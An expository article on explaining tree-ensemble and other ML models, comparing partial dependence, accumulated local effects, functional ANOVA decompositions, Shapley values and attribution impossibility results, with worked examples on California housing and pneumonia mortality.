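This curve is the answer if we ask which curves approximate f best when we write it as a constant plus one curve per variable. This follows from the rule, because the leftover f₁₂ contains nothing that a function of one variable could still explain. The table compares the four answers at ρ = 0.5. Its last column gives the variance left unexplained when we replace f with a constant plus both variables' curves.

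| Method | Curve for x₁ | Value at x₁ = 2 | Slope at x₁ = 2 | Variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | x₁ | 2 | 1 | 29% |
| Conditional average | 1.5x₁ + 0.5(x₁² − 1) | 4.5 | 3.5 | 29% |
| Accumulated local effects | x₁ + 0.25(x₁² − 1) | 2.75 | 2 | 13% |
| Decomposition | x₁ + 0.4(x₁² − 1) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 11% |

The decomposition's curve loses the least, but it is still a poor guide to slopes. Its slope of 2.6 is too steep, because among cases with x₁ = 2, a small increase in x₁ raises f by an average of only 2 per unit, as accumulated local effects show.

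### Dividing the variance

With correlated inputs, the variance of f includes the covariances between its parts as well as their variances. Bastian and Rabitz therefore use two shares for each part, following earlier work by Li and Rabitz. The structural share is the part's variance divided by the variance of f. The correlative share is the sum of the part's covariances with all the other parts, divided by the variance of f. The part's importance S is the sum of its two shares, and the values of S for all the parts add up to 1.

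The variance of f is 3 + 2ρ + ρ², or 4.25 at ρ = 0.5. The main effect of x₁ has variance 1 + 2a² = 1.32, which is a structural share of 0.311. Its covariance with the main effect of x₂ is ρ + 2a²ρ² = 0.58, which is a correlative share of 0.136. The importance of x₁ is the sum of these shares, 0.447, and x₂ has the same importance. The interaction has variance 0.45 and no covariance with the main effects, so its importance is 0.106. Its share was a third at ρ = 0 and is about a tenth here because the correlation makes more of x₁x₂ predictable from one variable at a time.

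If we use conditional averages instead, the curve for each variable has variance 2.75, or 0.647 of the total. The two shares add up to 1.29, even before counting the interaction. Each share correctly measures how well one variable alone predicts f. But each also includes the information that variable carries about the other, so adding the shares counts the shared information twice.

The decomposition is awkward in its own way because its shares can be negative. In the function 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ with ρ = −0.9, the main effects are the two terms. The second has variance 0.25 and a covariance of −0.9 with the first, so its share of the total variance of 2.45 is −0.27, while the first variable's share is 1.27. An analyst who keeps only variables with importance above a positive threshold would discard x₂, although the function uses it. Reporting the structural and correlative shares separately makes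 the cancellation visible.

### Is partial dependence accurate below a correlation of 0.3?

Bastian and Rabitz report that partial dependence is accurate for f when the correlation is below roughly 0.3 and becomes increasingly distorted above that. Their evidence is the combined importance of the two main effects. At ρ = 1 and ρ = −1, each variable determines the other, so f effectively has one input and the main effects should account for all the variance, giving a total of 1. They report that the decomposition gives this total in both cases, while partial dependence gives 4/3 and 2.

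Those two totals contain a centring error. The partial dependence curve 1 + x₁ has mean 1, but the calculation subtracts the mean of f, which is 1 + ρ. This leaves x₁ − ρ, whose mean is −ρ instead of zero. The calculation then treats the mean square of x₁ − ρ as its variance, which adds ρ² for each variable, and the same offset inflates the covariance. A constant offset can't explain any variance, so these extra terms don't belong in the totals. With proper centring, the combined importance is (2 + 2ρ)/(3 + 2ρ + ρ²).

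| ρ | Decomposition | Partial dependence, as published | Partial dependence, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The close agreement at 0.3 was a coincidence, because at low correlations the offset adds almost exactly as much as partial dependence leaves out. Without the offset, partial dependence falls short by 9 percentage points at ρ = 0.3 and by 13 at ρ = −0.3. The curves also differ noticeably at these correlations. At ρ = 0.3 and x₁ = 2, partial dependence gives 2 and the decomposition gives 2.83.

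Partial dependence and the decomposition still diverge as the correlation grows, and only the decomposition accounts for all the variance at the extremes. But partial dependence understates the main effects instead of overstating them. At ρ = −1, for example, x₂ equals −x₁ and f is 1 − x₁². The two partial dependence curves are x₁ and −x₁, which cancel and leave all the variance to the interaction.

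The 0.3 threshold fails even for this function, and no single threshold could hold for all functions. If f had no interaction, partial dependence would agree with the decomposition at every correlation short of ±1. "Accurate" here means only "close to the decomposition". The curve x₁ is an exact answer to the question partial dependence addresses, at any correlation.

Training the model adds a further source of error. Bastian and Rabitz fitted boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) to samples of 1,000 cases from f. As the correlation grew, the models' partial dependence moved away from that of f. Bastian and Rabitz suggest that biases in tree algorithms may be responsible, but extrapolation into regions without data seems at least as likely, given what happened to Apley and Zhu's tree.

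### True to the formula or true to the data

The decomposition's curve for x₁ bends, even though f contains no x₁² term. With x₂ held fixed, f is a straight line in x₁ with slope 1 + x₂, whatever the correlation. One can fairly object that the bend comes from how the inputs vary together and does not belong in an explanation of f.

Chen and colleagues tested the two positions using Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the variables. A variable's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the variables could become known. An analyst can average over the variables not yet known using the whole population, as partial dependence does, or using only the cases that match the known values, as conditional averages do.

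One study trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features in two ways, one that ignored correlations between features and one that accounted for them. It then replaced the features with their population averages, starting from the top of each ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the ranking that ignored correlations, because the other ranking gave credit to features that the model barely used or didn't use at all, and changing those does little to lower the predicted risk.

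In a model of five-year mortality that did not include body mass index, the conditional version still gave that variable some importance, because it is correlated with variables such as waist circumference. That would mislead an applicant, but it could help an auditor check whether a model relies on a sensitive attribute through its proxies.

The conditional version did better when the aim was to learn about the data. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the version that ignores correlations. But when they used an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes, the version that ignores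 correlations spread credit across them too. The conditional version's advantage may therefore have come partly from compensating for the choice of the lasso.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that explanations also disagree more when features are highly correlated. This is probably because correlation strengthens the Rashomon effect.

For f, the argument for the bend is strongest when ρ is close to 1. The data points then lie near the line x₁ = x₂, along which f is close to 1 + 2x + x², so two straight lines alone would mislead a reader about how the output varies in this population. Apley and Zhu make a similar argument about slopes. With a large positive ρ, as x₁ increases, the term x₁x₂ tends to fall when x₁ is negative and rise when x₁ is positive, as a parabola does. But they call the debate "largely academic", because nobody should interpret main effects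 on their own when interactions are strong.

They also object that decompositions with uncorrelated main effects give the wrong answer even for x₁ + x₂. That is true of those decompositions, but hierarchical orthogonality lets main effects be correlated and returns exactly x₁ and x₂. It also assigns no effect to a variable that the formula doesn't use, as long as the parts of the decomposition are unique. If the model is x₁ alone, the main effect for x₂ is zero, while the conditional average for x₂ is ρx₂.

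The dispute about the decomposition is therefore narrower than the one about conditional averages. It concerns only how much of an interaction to assign to single variables, and the best choice depends on how the reader will use the curve. The decomposition gives readers who will see only main effects the closest picture of how f behaves in the population, but anyone who wants to change x₁ for a particular case also needs the interaction. Raising x₁ lowers f in the roughly 16% of cases where x₂ is below −1, although the partial dependence curve rises everywhere.

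In *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, Zhao (2024) argues that neither the formula nor the data can settle such questions without causal assumptions. Partial dependence matches a standard formula for adjusting for confounders, variables that affect both a cause and its outcome. Accumulated local effects match the direct effect of x₁, which excludes any effect that passes through x₂. Each causal interpretation requires assumptions about how the inputs influence one another.

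In one of Zhao's examples, x₁ and x₂ are independent random signs, +1 or −1, and the model's output is x₂. Flipping x₁ has no effect on the output if x₂ is generated separately, but if x₂ is the product of x₁ and a third random sign, flipping x₁ also flips x₂ and the output. The formula and the joint distribution of x₁ and x₂ are the same in both cases, and all four curves for x₁ are flat in both.

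Zhao concludes that explanations of a black box are "really meaningful only when they are causal". This claim seems right for someone who intends to change x₁ in the world, but too strong for someone auditing a formula, who can set its inputs to any values.

### An exact form for the parts

The parts of f were easy to find by hand because the inputs were normal and the formula was short. For most correlated inputs, hierarchical orthogonality gave conditions that the parts had to satisfy but no formula for them. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) give a formula for inputs that take a limited number of values.

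With two yes-or-no inputs, coded 1 and 0, the method gives each value a sign, say plus for 0 and minus for 1. The building block for the interaction is the product of the two signs divided by the probability of that combination. To check that it is uncorrelated with any function of x₁, we multiply it by that function and average, weighting each combination by its probability. The weights cancel the division, so for each value of x₁ the two terms, one for each value of x₂, are equal in size and opposite in sign, and they sum to zero. The same cancellation works for more variables, and for more categories if each category is contrasted with the last.

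Suppose that the inputs agree 80% of the time and the model outputs 1 only when both are 1. The constant is the mean output, 0.4, and the other parts are as follows:

| x₁, x₂ | Probability | Output | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.4 |
| 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.4 |
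| 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Each row plus the constant adds up to the output. For either value of x₁, the interaction averages 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0, as the rule requires.

In general, the sizes of the parts come from solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each possible combination of values, which is practical up to about 10,000 combinations. For larger problems, Ferrere and colleagues add building blocks one at a time, starting with main effects, and keep those that contribute something new. Main effects alone reproduced the output of a mushroom classifier with 22 variables almost perfectly. For a poker-hand classifier, main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance, which makes sense because knowing a single card barely helps predict whether a hand contains a pair.

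The parts are unique only if every combination of values has a positive probability. Sex and pregnancy violate this condition because only three of their four combinations occur. A constant and two main effects can reproduce any three outputs, so the data can't show whether there is an interaction. The method then leaves out the interaction for simplicity.

If one input is a copy of another, even the main effects are arbitrary. In one of Ferrere and colleagues' tests, x₃ was a copy of x₂ and the model was the sign of x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. Their procedure gave x₃ no importance, although the formula uses it, because x₂ came first in the list. The decomposition of our f divides the bend equally between the variables as ρ approaches 1, but at exactly ρ = 1 the inputs are identical and any other division fits equally well.

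For continuous inputs, Ferrere and colleagues replace the signs with Legendre polynomials, which all average zero between −1 and 1 except the constant one. Dividing a product of these polynomials by the joint density of the variables involved produces the same cancellation as before. They prove that the resulting functions form a stable basis, meaning that any model with finite variance can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way, and that small changes in the model produce only small changes in the coefficients.

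The proof requires the inputs to lie in a bounded box where their joint density stays between two positive constants. Normal inputs don't satisfy this, because they are unbounded and their density falls towards zero. Other work has studied whether the decomposition exists for unbounded inputs, and for f we could check the parts directly. Cutting off both inputs at ±3 would satisfy the condition, but with ρ = 0.5 the density at the corner (3, −3) is still about 66 million times lower than at the centre, so the theorem's guarantee of stability could be too weak to be useful. To decompose a trained model, an analyst must also estimate the densities from data, and Ferrere and colleagues do not yet have a theory of how errors in those estimates affect the parts.

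## California house prices: turning a trained model into a glass box

The decompositions so far began with a formula or a short table of probabilities. More often, an analyst has a trained model made of hundreds or thousands of decision trees and wants to decompose it. Bastian and Rabitz use the fact that a tree depends only on the variables it splits on, so a tree that splits only on x₁ and x₃ is a function of that pair. They group the trees by the variables involved, then remove from each group whatever functions of fewer variables can already explain, so that the result obeys hierarchical orthogonality.

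### A test with a known answer

They first tried this on the Ishigami function, a formula simple enough that we can work out its parts exactly:

f = sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁

The three inputs are independent and spread evenly between −π and π. The variable x₃ appears only in a product with sin x₁. Because sin x₁ averages to zero, x₃ has no main effect and its average curve is flat. But moving x₃ from 0 to π raises the output by 9.7 when x₁ is π/2 and lowers it by 9.7 when x₁ is −π/2.

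The average of x₃⁴ is about 19.5, so the last term adds 1.95 sin x₁ to the main effect of x₁, which becomes 2.95 sin x₁. The remainder, 0.1(x₃⁴ − 19.5) sin x₁, is the interaction.

Bastian and Rabitz trained boosted trees on 5,000 random points. They combined three ensembles of 1,000 trees each, with trees one, two and three levels deep, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

| Part | True share of variance | Share from boosted trees |
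|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| x₂ | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.04 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| All three | 0 | 0.01 |

The two real main effects are nearly exact. The interaction is slightly too small, and x₃ gets a weak main effect that is not in the formula.

Random forests did much worse, and adding trees, data or depth did not help. This is probably because x₃ is useless by itself. A tree gains nothing from splitting on x₃ until it has split on x₁, so it may rarely split on x₃ early on. Boosted trees also choose each split for its immediate gain, but each new tree is fitted to the errors of the earlier ones, so later trees can fit an interaction that the first trees miss.

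The test also shows that a common shortcut, measuring importance by how much the trees use each variable, can mislead. In the ensembles with trees up to three levels deep, usage was 0.40 for x₃, 0.32 for x₁ and 0.28 for x₂. The true relative importances are 0.20, 0.45 and 0.36 respectively, so the trees used the least important variable most. Trees can only approximate a curve in steps, and a steep surface probably needs many steps even if it accounts for little of the variance.

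### Income, latitude and longitude

The California housing data describe 20,640 small districts. The model has to predict a district's median house value from eight variables: median income, age of the houses, average numbers of rooms and bedrooms, population, average number of people per household, latitude and longitude. Bastian and Rabitz again combined three boosted ensembles, this time with 5,000 trees each. These are the largest parts:

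| Part | Structural share | Correlative share | Importance S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Latitude | 0.70 | −0.54 | 0.16 |
| Longitude | 0.66 | −0.52 | 0.14 |
| Latitude and longitude | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Household size | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Rooms | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Latitude's importance is only 0.16, which looks strange at first because its curve alone has 70% as much variance as the whole output.

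The explanation is that California slants from north-west to south-east, so districts further north tend to be further west. In the decomposition, predicted prices tend to fall towards the north and towards the east. San Francisco is about four degrees north and four degrees west of Los Angeles. Going from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the latitude curve lowers the predicted price by a large amount and the longitude curve offsets much of that drop. Each curve has a large variance because it swings widely over the length or breadth of the state, but for real districts the two swings mostly cancel. The structural share measures the size of the swings, and the correlative share measures how much they cancel. If nearly all the cancellation is between these two curves, the figures imply a correlation between them of about −0.8.

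The latitude curve shows how the predicted price changes when latitude changes and longitude stays fixed. On its own, it therefore doesn't describe how prices change on a drive north from Los Angeles to San Francisco, because that route also goes west. A place as far north as San Francisco and as far east as Los Angeles is almost exactly on the Nevada border, in mountains where hardly anyone lives.

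It makes more sense to treat latitude, longitude and their interaction together, as location. Their combined importance is 0.37, more than income's. Replacing latitude and longitude with position along the coast and distance from it would give two quite different curves for the same places, but would probably change the combined importance much less.

The trees' usage of a feature is a misleading guide to its importance here too. Income has the highest relative importance in the decomposition, at 0.26, but only the fifth-highest usage, at 0.12, behind longitude, latitude, household size and rooms.

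Bastian and Rabitz list only parts with an importance of at least 0.01, and these add up to 0.78. Trees three levels deep can produce parts of up to three variables, so eight inputs allow 92 possible parts, and more than eighty of them are missing from the list. Only three of those are main effects, which together add up to less than 0.03, so small interactions probably account for most of the missing 0.22. Income, for example, has a total importance of 0.32, of which 0.06 comes from interactions.

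Some of the missing share may also be prediction error. In the Ishigami test, the shares for one-level trees, which can't represent interactions, added up to well below 1. This suggests that the shares are fractions of the true output's variance, including variance the model misses.

### From splits to a grid

Hierarchical orthogonality is hard to impose on real data because it involves averages over all cases with exactly the same value of a variable. A sample may contain only one district with a given income. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, gets around this by replacing exact values with intervals. Little is lost, because a tree cannot distinguish between values that fall between the same two splits. The method, TreeHFD, works as follows:

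1. Take one tree and list every value at which it splits each variable. These values cut the range of each variable into intervals, and the intervals of all the variables form a grid. The tree's output is constant within each cell of the grid.
2. Give each part one unknown number for each of its cells. The main effect of income has one for each income interval, and the interaction of income with longitude has one for each combination of intervals. By default, the method includes only main effects and pairs, and only pairs that occur together on some path through the tree.
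3. Require each main effect to average zero over the data, and each interaction to average zero over the cases in any one interval of either variable. This is the discretised form of hierarchical orthogonality.
4. Find the numbers by least squares, minimising the squared gaps between the tree's output and the sum of the parts, plus the squared violations of the requirements in step 3.
5. Repeat this for every tree, and add up the results for each part.

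Suppose that a tree predicts $100,000 for every district with a low income. For districts with a high income, it predicts $200,000 in the east and $300,000 in the west. The tree has three end points, but the grid has four cells. The average prediction is $170,000, and the other parts, in thousands of dollars, are:

| District | Share of data | Prediction | Income | Longitude | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
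| Low income, east | 0.4 | 100 | −64 | −18 | 12 |
| Low income, west | 0.2 | 100 | −64 | 18 | −24 |
| High income, east | 0.1 | 200 | 96 | −18 | −48 |
| High income, west | 0.3 | 300 | 96 | 18 | 16 |

Adding the entries in each row to the average of 170 gives the prediction. The interaction averages zero among high-income districts, because 0.1 × 48 equals 0.3 × 16, and it also averages zero in each of the other three groups. With nine unknowns, counting the constant, and nine independent conditions, only one set of numbers satisfies them all.

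The tree does not use longitude when income is low. In the table, the longitude and interaction columns add up to −6 for both kinds of low-income district, so location makes no difference to their predictions. But someone who saw only the longitude curve would conclude that being in the west adds $36,000 everywhere.

Each tree has its own grid, so the requirements hold exactly within each tree but only approximately for the whole ensemble. If a cell contains no data, TreeHFD gives it the value of the neighbouring cell with the most data, which is a guess.

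Bénard tested the method on the formula sin(2πx₁) + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ plus noise. The six inputs were normal, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and x₅ and x₆ had no effect. The true parts are calculated as they were for the two-variable formula in the previous section, where the interaction had a variance of 0.45. With 5,000 cases and 100 boosted trees, the mean squared error of each of the two interactions was 0.04, about 9% of its variance. The curves for x₅ and x₆ were almost exactly flat, although both inputs are correlated with the others.

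When a random forest replaced the boosted trees, the errors of the two interactions rose to 0.10 and 0.29. The second error is nearly two thirds of that interaction's variance. Bénard also attributes this to forests choosing splits one variable at a time. The same weakness appears with two different decomposition methods, so it probably comes from the forests.

On nine public datasets, main effects and pairwise interactions reproduced 97% to 99.9% of the variance of the boosted trees' predictions. For California housing, the trees explained 83% of the variance in house values, and TreeHFD reproduced about 99% of the variance of the trees' predictions. The longitude curve peaks clearly at the San Francisco Bay Area. The interaction of latitude and longitude accounted for 4% of the variance, close to the structural share of 6% that Bastian and Rabitz found with different trees and a different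 method.

A decomposition can faithfully describe a poor model. On a nutrition dataset, the trees explained only 20% of the variance in the outcome, and TreeHFD reproduced all but 3% of their predictions. Bénard proves that the parts of the model are close to the parts of the true relationship if the model's error is small and the density of the data varies little within each cell. This result makes Breiman's argument for trusting accurate models more precise, and applies to whole curves as well as to importances.

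The method's running time grows linearly with the number of cases, and the six-variable test took less than a minute on an ordinary computer. But with many variables, the time grows exponentially with the depth of the trees, so the method suits boosted ensembles better than forests of deep trees. It also needs access to the trees themselves, which the owner of a commercial model may refuse.

### What pairs leave out

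Ferrere and colleagues need only a model's predictions, so they can use their method on any model. They fit the building blocks from the end of the previous section, which are products of polynomials divided by an estimated density, to those predictions. They tried this on six datasets with 8 to 81 variables, using boosted trees, neural networks and two kinds of model that are additive by construction, one with pairwise interactions and one without.

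In every combination they report, parts of order one and two reproduced at least 85% of the variance of the model's predictions, and in several cases main effects alone were enough to do so. The results for California housing were:

| Model | Variance in house values explained | Parts used | Model variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 84% | Main effects and pairs | 86% |
| Neural network | 81% | Main effects | 88% |
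| Additive, with pairs | 83% | Main effects and pairs | 89% |
| Additive, no interactions | 76% | Main effects | 94% |

Most of the 14% missing for the boosted trees probably comes from the method's approximations rather than from interactions among three or more variables. The last two rows show losses for models that have no such interactions. The additive model without interactions is exactly a sum of one-variable curves, so main effects should reproduce all of it, but 6% is missing. For the additive model with pairs, 11% is missing. These losses must come from the method, which uses polynomials of limited degree and a rough estimate of the density. In addition, Bénard reproduced all but 1% of a similar model of the same data using no interactions beyond pairs.

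The results therefore support the assumption that low-order parts are usually enough, at least for tables of this size and models of this kind. The support is stronger than it looks from the 85% alone.

But a small remainder can be important, because variance is an average over all cases. Suppose that a decomposition is exact for 99% of districts and wrong by the same amount in each of the other 1%, which is about 200 districts in the housing data. If the remainder is 1% of the variance, the error in those districts is about one standard deviation of the predictions. If the remainder is 14%, the error could be 3.7 standard deviations. The remainder could therefore hide a rule that applies to one small group, such as old houses in a particular town with a particular household size, or a sharp local peak that the polynomials smooth over. An auditor should look at where the decomposition and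 the model disagree most, as well as at the overall percentage.

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to look for interactions that the curves miss. The method takes the small differences in prediction that accumulated local effects average, and examines how they vary among cases with nearly the same value of a variable. If that variable has no interactions, the differences are all the same. In the Ishigami function, the output changes with x₃ at a rate of 0.4x₃³ sin x₁, which varies with x₁ even though the average curve for x₃ is flat.

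The method then fits this variation with a sum of curves, one for each of the other variables. If variables interact only in pairs, this sum can explain all of the variation, so a poor fit is a sign of interactions among three or more variables. Heiß and colleagues found that the method works less well when inputs are strongly correlated, as latitude and longitude are.

### Sharing one prediction among the variables

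A homeowner who disagrees with a valuation wants an explanation of one prediction, and may not be able to use a set of curves for the whole state. The most popular tool for explaining single predictions is SHAP, which reports Shapley values. When the inputs are independent, these can be calculated by a shorter method than averaging a variable's contributions over every possible order. The method, which Ferrere and colleagues trace to work by Owen, evaluates each part of the decomposition for that prediction, divides it equally among its variables, and adds up each variable's shares.

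*GRANITE* uses the formula 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄ as an example. Suppose the four inputs are independent with mean 0, and consider a case where each equals 1. The average output is 0 and the output for this case is 6. The interaction contributes 3, x₃ contributes 1 and x₄ contributes 2. Splitting the interaction equally gives Shapley values of 1.5 each for x₁ and x₂, 1 for x₃ and 2 for x₄, which add up to 6.

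The definition in terms of orders gives the same result. If x₁ becomes known before x₂, it contributes nothing, because 3x₁x₂ averages to zero while x₂ is unknown. If x₁ becomes known after x₂, it contributes 3. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the average contribution is 1.5.

Now compare this with a model that has no interactions, 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄. For the same case, it has the same output and the same four Shapley values. But the two models respond very differently to changes:

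| Change to the case | Model with the interaction | Model without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| x₂ becomes −1 | 0 | 3 |
| x₁ and x₂ both become −1 | 6 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the Shapley values can't tell which of these models produced them. In the first model, neither x₁ nor x₂ has any effect of its own, but the equal split doesn't show this.

*GRANITE* distinguishes pure effects, which leave interactions out, from full effects, which count them entirely, and places Shapley values in between. Here, x₁ has a pure effect of 0, a Shapley value of 1.5 and a full effect of 3. Two tools can therefore report different effects for the same prediction and both be correct.

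*GRANITE* reduces this disagreement by dividing the data into regions where the interactions are weak and explaining each region separately. If x₂ can only be 1 or −1, the interaction among cases with x₂ = 1 is 3x₁, and the three measures agree. In a boosted-tree model of bicycle rentals, a single division removed 70% of the disagreement between full and pure effects, and three levels of division removed 96%. The most important division was between working days and other days, because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. The approach works less well when an interaction changes gradually, because it then takes many regions to make the disagreement small.

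### Shapley values with correlated inputs

When inputs are correlated, equal sharing no longer matches the definition based on orders, and the two ways of averaging that Chen and colleagues compared give different Shapley values.

Bénard compared the main effects and interactions from TreeSHAP, the standard software for tree ensembles, with three sets of exact answers for the six-variable formula. For the interaction of x₁ and x₂, TreeSHAP's mean squared error was 0.68 and 0.77 against the two usual Shapley definitions, and 0.35 against the decomposition with hierarchical orthogonality. TreeSHAP was therefore closest to a quantity it was not designed to estimate, and even that error is large for an interaction whose variance is only 0.45. Its total error against the decomposition also stopped falling after about 1,000 cases, while TreeHFD's continued to fall.

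On the housing data, TreeSHAP assigned 16% of the variance to the interaction of latitude and longitude, four times as much as TreeHFD did. This interaction had correlations of about 0.2 with the main effects, compared with 0.05 for TreeHFD, so some of that 16% belongs in the main effects. As a result, the values TreeSHAP assigned to longitude barely show the Bay Area peak. They are also noisy, so two districts with nearly the same longitude may get noticeably different values. A homeowner comparing explanations with a neighbour could easily mistake that noise for a meaningful difference.

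### What no list of attributions can show

Attribution methods, which assign each variable a number for a single prediction, have some limits that are unrelated to noise or correlation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and linear if its attributions for a sum of models are the sums of its attributions for each model. SHAP has both properties. The theorems also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model can change its behaviour near one case and make up for the change elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this assumption.

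Under these assumptions, the attributions for a case can be useless for determining how the model behaves near that case, for instance whether a small increase in a variable would raise or lower the output. Any rule that answers such a question from the attributions alone does no better than random guessing for some models in the class.

An example with one input shows why. Suppose that x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Model A outputs x, while model B outputs 1 − x when x is positive and −1 − x when x is negative. Both models have an average output of 0 and output 0.5 at x = 0.5, so any complete method must give x an attribution of 0.5 in both. Yet a small increase in x from there raises A's output and lowers B's. B falls everywhere except at zero, where it jumps up. The attributions to x would still match if we added the same functions of other variables to both models, because a linear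 method would give both models the same extra attributions.

One reply is that attributions only compare a case with the average, and the case is 0.5 above average in both models. This is correct, but people who receive an attribution often want to know what they could change, and they can easily mistake the comparison for an answer to that question.

The problem also arises in models less odd than B, which answers the objection that B is contrived and the theorems describe only the worst case. Any curve with a peak has points of equal height on either side, where the attribution is the same and the slopes are opposite. The longitude curve for California has such a peak at the Bay Area, and the bicycle model has one for temperature, because people rent fewer bicycles when it is very hot or very cold. If the model must be a straight line, the theorems do not apply and the attribution does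 reveal the slope, because a positive attribution for an above-average value means that the output rises with the variable.

A dependence curve avoids the difficulty because it shows the slope as well as the height. The theorems cover methods that reduce each variable to one number per case, which gives a kind of importance but no dependence. They therefore lend some support to Bastian and Rabitz's view that an interpretation needs both.

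Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. Someone who wants to know whether a higher median income would raise a district's predicted price can increase the income, run the model again and compare the two predictions. This requires no theory of attribution. It works well when the changed district still resembles districts in the data. But if a San Francisco district is given the longitude of Los Angeles and keeps its own latitude, the model will predict a price for a spot on the Nevada border, where it has almost no data.

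## Pneumonia risk: a model built to be read

Decomposing a trained model into low-order parts usually leaves some error. An analyst can avoid this by training a model that consists of main effects and a few pair interactions from the start. The best-known argument for doing so comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die.

The project's doctors wanted to treat low-risk patients at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 US hospitals. Medical experts chose 46 variables, including age, other illnesses, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

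One of the eight was a rule learner, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. It searched the data for rules such as "if age is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, the risk is low". A second program then picked a subset of them. The mistake that mattered most to the doctors was calling a patient low-risk who then died. When this mistake counted no more than the opposite one, the rules classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but only because they called nearly everyone low-risk. When it counted 30 times as much, the rules called 1,521 patients low-risk, and 15 of those died. The doctors considered that 1% death rate acceptable, although overall accuracy had fallen to 45%.

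### A rule about asthma

Two decades later, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, reported with Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the rule learner had linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients.

The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. A doctor who relied on the rule to send them home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

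The 1997 paper doesn't mention the rule, but it does state an assumption that the rule violates. Because everyone in the database was a hospital patient, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

The project's neural networks had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. The team knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma patients or without the asthma variable, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody knew about. Caruana and colleagues suggest pregnancy as an example, since pregnant women may also get aggressive treatment. Pregnancy was not among the 46 variables, so a network could have picked it up only indirectly, for instance from age and sex. The team decided to use only models that people could read, such as logistic regression.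 That model also gave asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

### A sum of curves and surfaces

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same patients with a generalized additive model that also includes some pairs of variables:

log odds of death = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each fᵢ is a curve of any shape, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface drawn as a heat map. The pneumonia model has 46 one-variable terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so 56 graphs show the whole model.

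They compared models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The second column below comes from a smaller dataset, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) analysed in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. This dataset includes patients treated at home. A "dire outcome" means death, a severe complication or certain admissions to intensive care.

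| Model | Death (14,199 patients) | Dire outcome (2,287 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | – |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | – |
| Curves only | 0.854 | – |
| Curves and pairs | 0.858 | – |
| Rules | – | 0.851 |
| Best neural network | about 0.86 | 0.863 |

The first figure for the neural network is approximate because Caruana and colleagues say only that it beat logistic regression by about 0.02. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this work, describes the new model as equal to the best of the old networks. With 451 deaths among the test patients, each figure in the first column has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the ranking of models with close scores is uncertain.

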